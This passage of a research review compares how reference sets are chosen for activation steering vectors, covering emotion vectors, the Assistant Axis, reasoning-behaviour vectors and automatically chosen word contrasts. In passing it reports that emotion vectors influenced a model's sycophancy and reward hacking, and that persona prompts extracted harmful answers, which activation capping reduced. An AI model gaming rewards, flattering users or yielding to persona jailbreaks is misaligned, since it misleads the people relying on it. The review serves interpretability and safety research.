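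This agreement is good evidence that the arrangement carries over to another model, but not evidence for any particular choice of reference. Replacing $\mu_G$ with a neutral mean, or with the mean for sadness, adds the same vector to all 171 emotion vectors. Principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting the average of its inputs, which removes that vector, so the axes and their correlations with human ratings would be the same with any shared reference. The results for smaller sets of emotions have the same limitation. They show whether the axes depend on which emotions are included, but the change in the grand mean does not affect the axes.

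Tests of individual vectors do depend on the reference. According to Khan and colleagues, the original vectors influenced Claude's preferences, its sycophancy and its reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The replication was designed to change only the model, so it inherits the list of emotions and the grand mean. How much a different list would matter follows from the algebra. Dropping emotion $j$ from a list of $K$ changes every unfiltered vector by

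$$\frac{\mu_j-\mu_G}{K-1}$$

For $K=171$, this is 0.6% of the dropped emotion's own vector, so dropping any single emotion has little effect. The balance between pleasant and unpleasant emotions matters more, as the example of calm showed.

Khan and colleagues tested the neutral filter but not the use of seven emotions as each reference. They removed the main axes of 12,810 neutral texts from their eight emotion vectors and compared the filtered vectors with the raw ones. Filtering improved emotion detection and the vectors' alignment with a direction for positive sentiment, but it didn't consistently help a classifier recognize sentiment from the emotion scores.

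For steering, Khan and colleagues averaged the vectors of the four positive emotions and subtracted the average of the four negative ones. The raw version changed the model's sentiment judgments less than the strongest of 50 random directions did, and the filtered version changed them more. The comparison favors filtering somewhat, because they chose the layer using only filtered vectors. It also can't test the choice of reference, because the reference cancels when one group of emotions is subtracted from the other.

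Their ablation experiment would also have given the same results with joint contrasts or pairwise differences, because it removed the whole space spanned by the eight raw vectors, and both sets span the same space. On tweets, this reduced the two models' accuracy by 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than removing random spaces with matched effects on the activations. On film reviews, none of the extra losses was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

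A high score on one of these vectors doesn't show that a text expresses the emotion. In the replication, at least 52% of the vectors activated most strongly on a token without conceptual content. Some of the vectors' arrangement may also come from vocabulary, because the model's input embeddings, which carry no context, already correlate at 0.48 with human ratings of pleasantness, though only at 0.18 with ratings of arousal.

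### The default assistant against many roles

Lu and colleagues looked for a direction that measures how far a chat model has moved from its usual assistant persona. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, among them a consultant, a ghost and a pirate, and asked 240 questions under every prompt. They collected 1,200 answers from the default assistant to the same questions, either with no system prompt or with one such as "Respond as yourself". A judge model then sorted the role answers by how fully the model had taken on the role. With $R$ as the number of roles that have at least ten fully role-played answers, the Assistant Axis is

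$$v=\mu_{\text{default}}-\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\mu_r$$

Every role in the sum has the same weight, however many of its answers passed the filter. Under the filter, an answer counts as fully role-played only if the model doesn't mention being an AI, whereas the default assistant is free to mention it. The axis may therefore partly measure whether a text contains such statements.

The default assistant isn't one of the roles, whereas joy is one of the emotions, so whatever all the role-played answers share stays in the axis at full strength. This suits Lu and colleagues, who want to detect departures from the assistant in any direction, but the axis doesn't separate good departures from bad ones. They found that "angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from the assistant, although the demon prompt led to more harmful answers. Across roles, position on the axis correlated with the rate of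 harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, so it explains at most about a quarter of the variance in that rate.

Steering away from the assistant also doesn't lead to one particular persona. Qwen 3 32B tended to describe an invented human life as its own, Gemma 2 27B more often adopted nonhuman identities, and Llama 3.3 70B did both about equally often. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma produced mystical, theatrical prose.

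Steering toward the assistant has a clearer use. Lu and colleagues tested it on prompts that use a persona to extract harmful answers, which succeeded 65% to 89% of the time without steering. Adding the axis reduced the harmful answers significantly. They also developed activation capping, which changes an activation only if its score on the axis is below a threshold $\tau$:

$$h\leftarrow h-v\cdot\min(v\cdot h-\tau,\;0)$$

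If $v$ has length 1, this raises any score below $\tau$ to exactly $\tau$ and leaves higher scores unchanged. Capping at several layers reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four benchmarks. The choice of roles affects both $v$ and $\tau$, because Lu and colleagues also set $\tau$ from the scores of their role and trait answers.

The main experiments used every role without reweighting any. The cosine between the axis and the first principal component of the roles was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. This component runs from characters such as ghosts and bards to professions such as reviewers and consultants. A cosine of 0.71 is high for vectors with thousands of entries, but it means the component accounts for only about half of the axis's squared length.

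Steering with either direction had similar effects, but capping along the principal component prevented fewer harmful answers. In Llama 3.1 70B, the component did not clearly identify the assistant, which is a good reason to prefer the explicit contrast. When Lu and colleagues replaced the roles with 240 traits, the main component again separated traits expected of an assistant, such as calm, from others, such as bitter.

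These results suggest that the axis doesn't depend on a few odd roles, but they don't show how it would change with a different mix of roles. Consultants and reviewers lie close to the assistant, so leaving them out would move the average role toward fantastical roles such as ghosts and turn the axis toward the principal component. Recomputing the axis from professional roles alone and from fantastical roles alone would measure this directly and require no new text.

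### A general average as the reference

Venhoff and colleagues used the average over their full dataset of reasoning chains as the reference. They distinguished six behaviors and extracted steering vectors for four: backtracking, expressing uncertainty, testing examples and adding knowledge. For each labelled passage, they also included the token just before it, where the activations may determine the model's next behavior. They chose the layer by estimating how much adding the vector there would change the model's next-token predictions, and excluded early layers where the vectors resembled the embeddings of particular words.

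In three distilled models, adding a vector made its target behavior more frequent on 50 new tasks, and subtracting it made the behavior less frequent. GPT-4o labelled both the training passages and, as far as the paper describes, the steered output. If GPT-4o tends to label any sentence beginning with "Wait" as backtracking, a vector for that word would also pass this test.

The vectors for uncertainty and backtracking had a moderately positive cosine. Venhoff and colleagues attribute this to models often expressing doubt before changing course. The reference could also contribute to the similarity, since common behaviors weigh more in it. If the six class parts were perpendicular and equally long, and the behaviors equally common, any two vectors would have a cosine of −0.2. If one behavior instead made up half of the text and the others a tenth each, the vectors for any two of the rarer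 behaviors would have a cosine of 0.09, because both subtract a large share of the common one. This cosine is too small to explain a moderate similarity, so uncertainty and backtracking probably share something.

Subtracting the mean for uncertainty from the mean for backtracking would show what remains of backtracking after removing uncertainty. Venhoff and colleagues report no test with this or any other reference. Readers can't recover the difference by subtracting the two final vectors, because rescaling removed their original lengths.

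For single words, Lindsey (2025) used a similar reference. He asked a model to "Tell me about" a word, recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other words. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, adapted this to study a model that processes both images and text. They used the word alone as the prompt and read the activation at the word itself:

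$$v_w=a(w)-\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}a(b_i)$$

The baseline words $b_i$ range from "gondola" to "knowledge", and subtracting their average removes the shared offset, as in mean-centring.

To validate the vectors, Wybitul and colleagues started from a gray image and changed it until its activations in Gemma 3 4B had a high cosine similarity with the vector for a word. They then asked GPT-5 what the image showed. With vectors from the first layer, GPT-5 recognized more than half of the animals and activities and about 70% of the seasons when the question named the category. Without that hint, it reliably recognized only animals. It almost never recognized famous people or nationalities. Recognition by a different model is strong evidence that a vector contains visual information about its concept, but a failure could come from the process of generating the image rather than from the vector.

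When the reference is a mixed list of words, the vector for "cat" keeps what animals have in common, and a recognizable cat needs both this shared part and the part specific to cats. GPT-5 received the category as a hint in the question, which reduced the need for the shared part. A smaller test with "apple" and "orange" provides a useful check against a confusable negative. Each vector had a higher cosine with photographs of the matching fruit in early and late layers, but in the middle layers both were more similar to white noise than to any of the fruit.

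The vectors also can't separate a concept from the word for it, and many of the generated images contained written words describing the concept instead of depicting it. Each target is a single word in a single prompt, so its peculiarities aren't averaged out over multiple examples.

The main experiments all use the same list of baseline words. If the words' individual parts are perpendicular and equally long, replacing all 100 words would give a vector whose cosine with the original is 0.99, so the exact choice of words may hardly matter, though a list with a different composition, such as 100 animals, could make a large difference. Lindsey found that the method gives effective directions without contrasting pairs of prompts, which supports the general approach more than the particular list.

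### Choosing the contrast automatically

*AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for choosing the negatives. The goal is to steer a model from a source word to a related target word, such as from "treasury" to "bank", and the source serves as the negative class.

The procedure takes candidate negatives from WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. GPT-4o then rates whether each candidate belongs to the same field as the target, has a distinct meaning and could be confused with it. Words at a medium distance from the target received the highest ratings, because near-synonyms offer too little contrast and distant words change the subject.

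GPT-4o then writes 500 pairs of clue lists for each pair of words. One list for "bank" might be money, finance, teller and account, while the matching list for "treasury" might be money, finance, bonds and reserve. Subtracting the mean activation for one word's lists from the mean for the other's cancels the shared clues. Four filters reduce the 500 pairs to about 130 by removing clues that give away the answer, lists that fail a second check by GPT-4o, contrasts that a linear classifier detects in the model's activations with an AUC below 0.70, and near-duplicates.

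The layer and strength are tuned to maximize the shift toward the target with the least damage to fluency, but the filters don't optimize the contrast for steering. In the main test, a language model rated the shift toward the target from 0 to 2 on unfinished sentences. The table gives averages over 15 target words in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Vector | Sentence suggests the target | Suggests a source used in the vector | Suggests a held-out source | Suggests an unrelated word |
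|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 1.28 | 0.66 | – | 0.18 |
| One source, no classifier filter | 0.84 | 0.44 | – | 0.32 |
| Average over five sources | 1.46 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.23 |

Removing the classifier filter did more harm than removing any of the other three filters. This shows that screening a contrast using the model's own activations can help.

The last row comes close to comparing a pairwise reference directly with a joint one, because it averages five pairwise vectors. The joint vector scored higher and also worked on source words that hadn't contributed to it. According to Wang and colleagues, the vector built only from "treasury" often failed when a sentence suggested "lender", producing some other neighboring word instead. But the paper reports no score for the single-source vectors on held-out sources, and the second column covers one source in the first row and five in the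 last. The joint vector also used five times as many clue lists. The first column compares the same sentences, but they are the easiest, because the model already tends to complete them with the target word.

Wang and colleagues also measured how much a pairwise vector depends on its reference. For three targets, vectors built from different sources had cosines of only about 0.3 to 0.4 with one another. If the class parts were perpendicular and equal in length, the cosines would be 0.5, and related sources should raise them further. A likely reason for the lower values is that the target's examples also change with the source. "Bonds" and "reserve" distinguish a treasury from a bank, but different clues on both sides distinguish a lender from a bank. The directions for "bank" are therefore specific to each comparison, even though all the source words are related.

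Wang and colleagues also tested the clue lists on behavior, choosing three sources by hand for each target. For honesty, the sources were sycophancy, hedging and sidestepping. They compared this method with contrastive activation addition, which uses a single opposite.

| Method | Refusal, harmful requests | Refusal, harmless requests | Honesty, false claims | Honesty, reasonable claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
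| No steering | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 1.36 | 0.58 | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| Average over three sources | 1.66 | 0.28 | 1.54 | 0.30 |

A high score is good in the first and third columns and bad in the other two, where it means refusing or disagreeing without reason. The vector from three sources did better in all four columns, but it came from clue lists, while the other vector came from multiple-choice questions. The paper gives no score for a single-source clue-list vector, so the result supports the procedure as a whole, and the number of sources may have contributed little.

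### The cases compared

| Case | Reference | Assumption about the negatives | Check of the negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona vectors | Answers under an opposing prompt | One opposite can stand for the absence of the trait | New prompt writers and new forms of text, but no second opposite |
| Emotion vectors | Average of 171 emotions | The list has a suitable mix of emotions | Smaller lists, which test only the main axes; neutral filter tested separately on eight emotions |
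| Assistant Axis | Average of the fully played roles | All departures from the assistant can count as one class | Comparison with the roles' main axis; no roles dropped or reweighted in the main experiments |
| Reasoning behaviors | Average of the full dataset | The dataset's mix of behaviors is a suitable background | None reported |
| Single words | Average of 100 other words | The words share only a general part with the target | None in the main experiments |
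| Automatically chosen words | One related word, or the average over several | Confusable words isolate the target's meaning | One source against five, and held-out sources |
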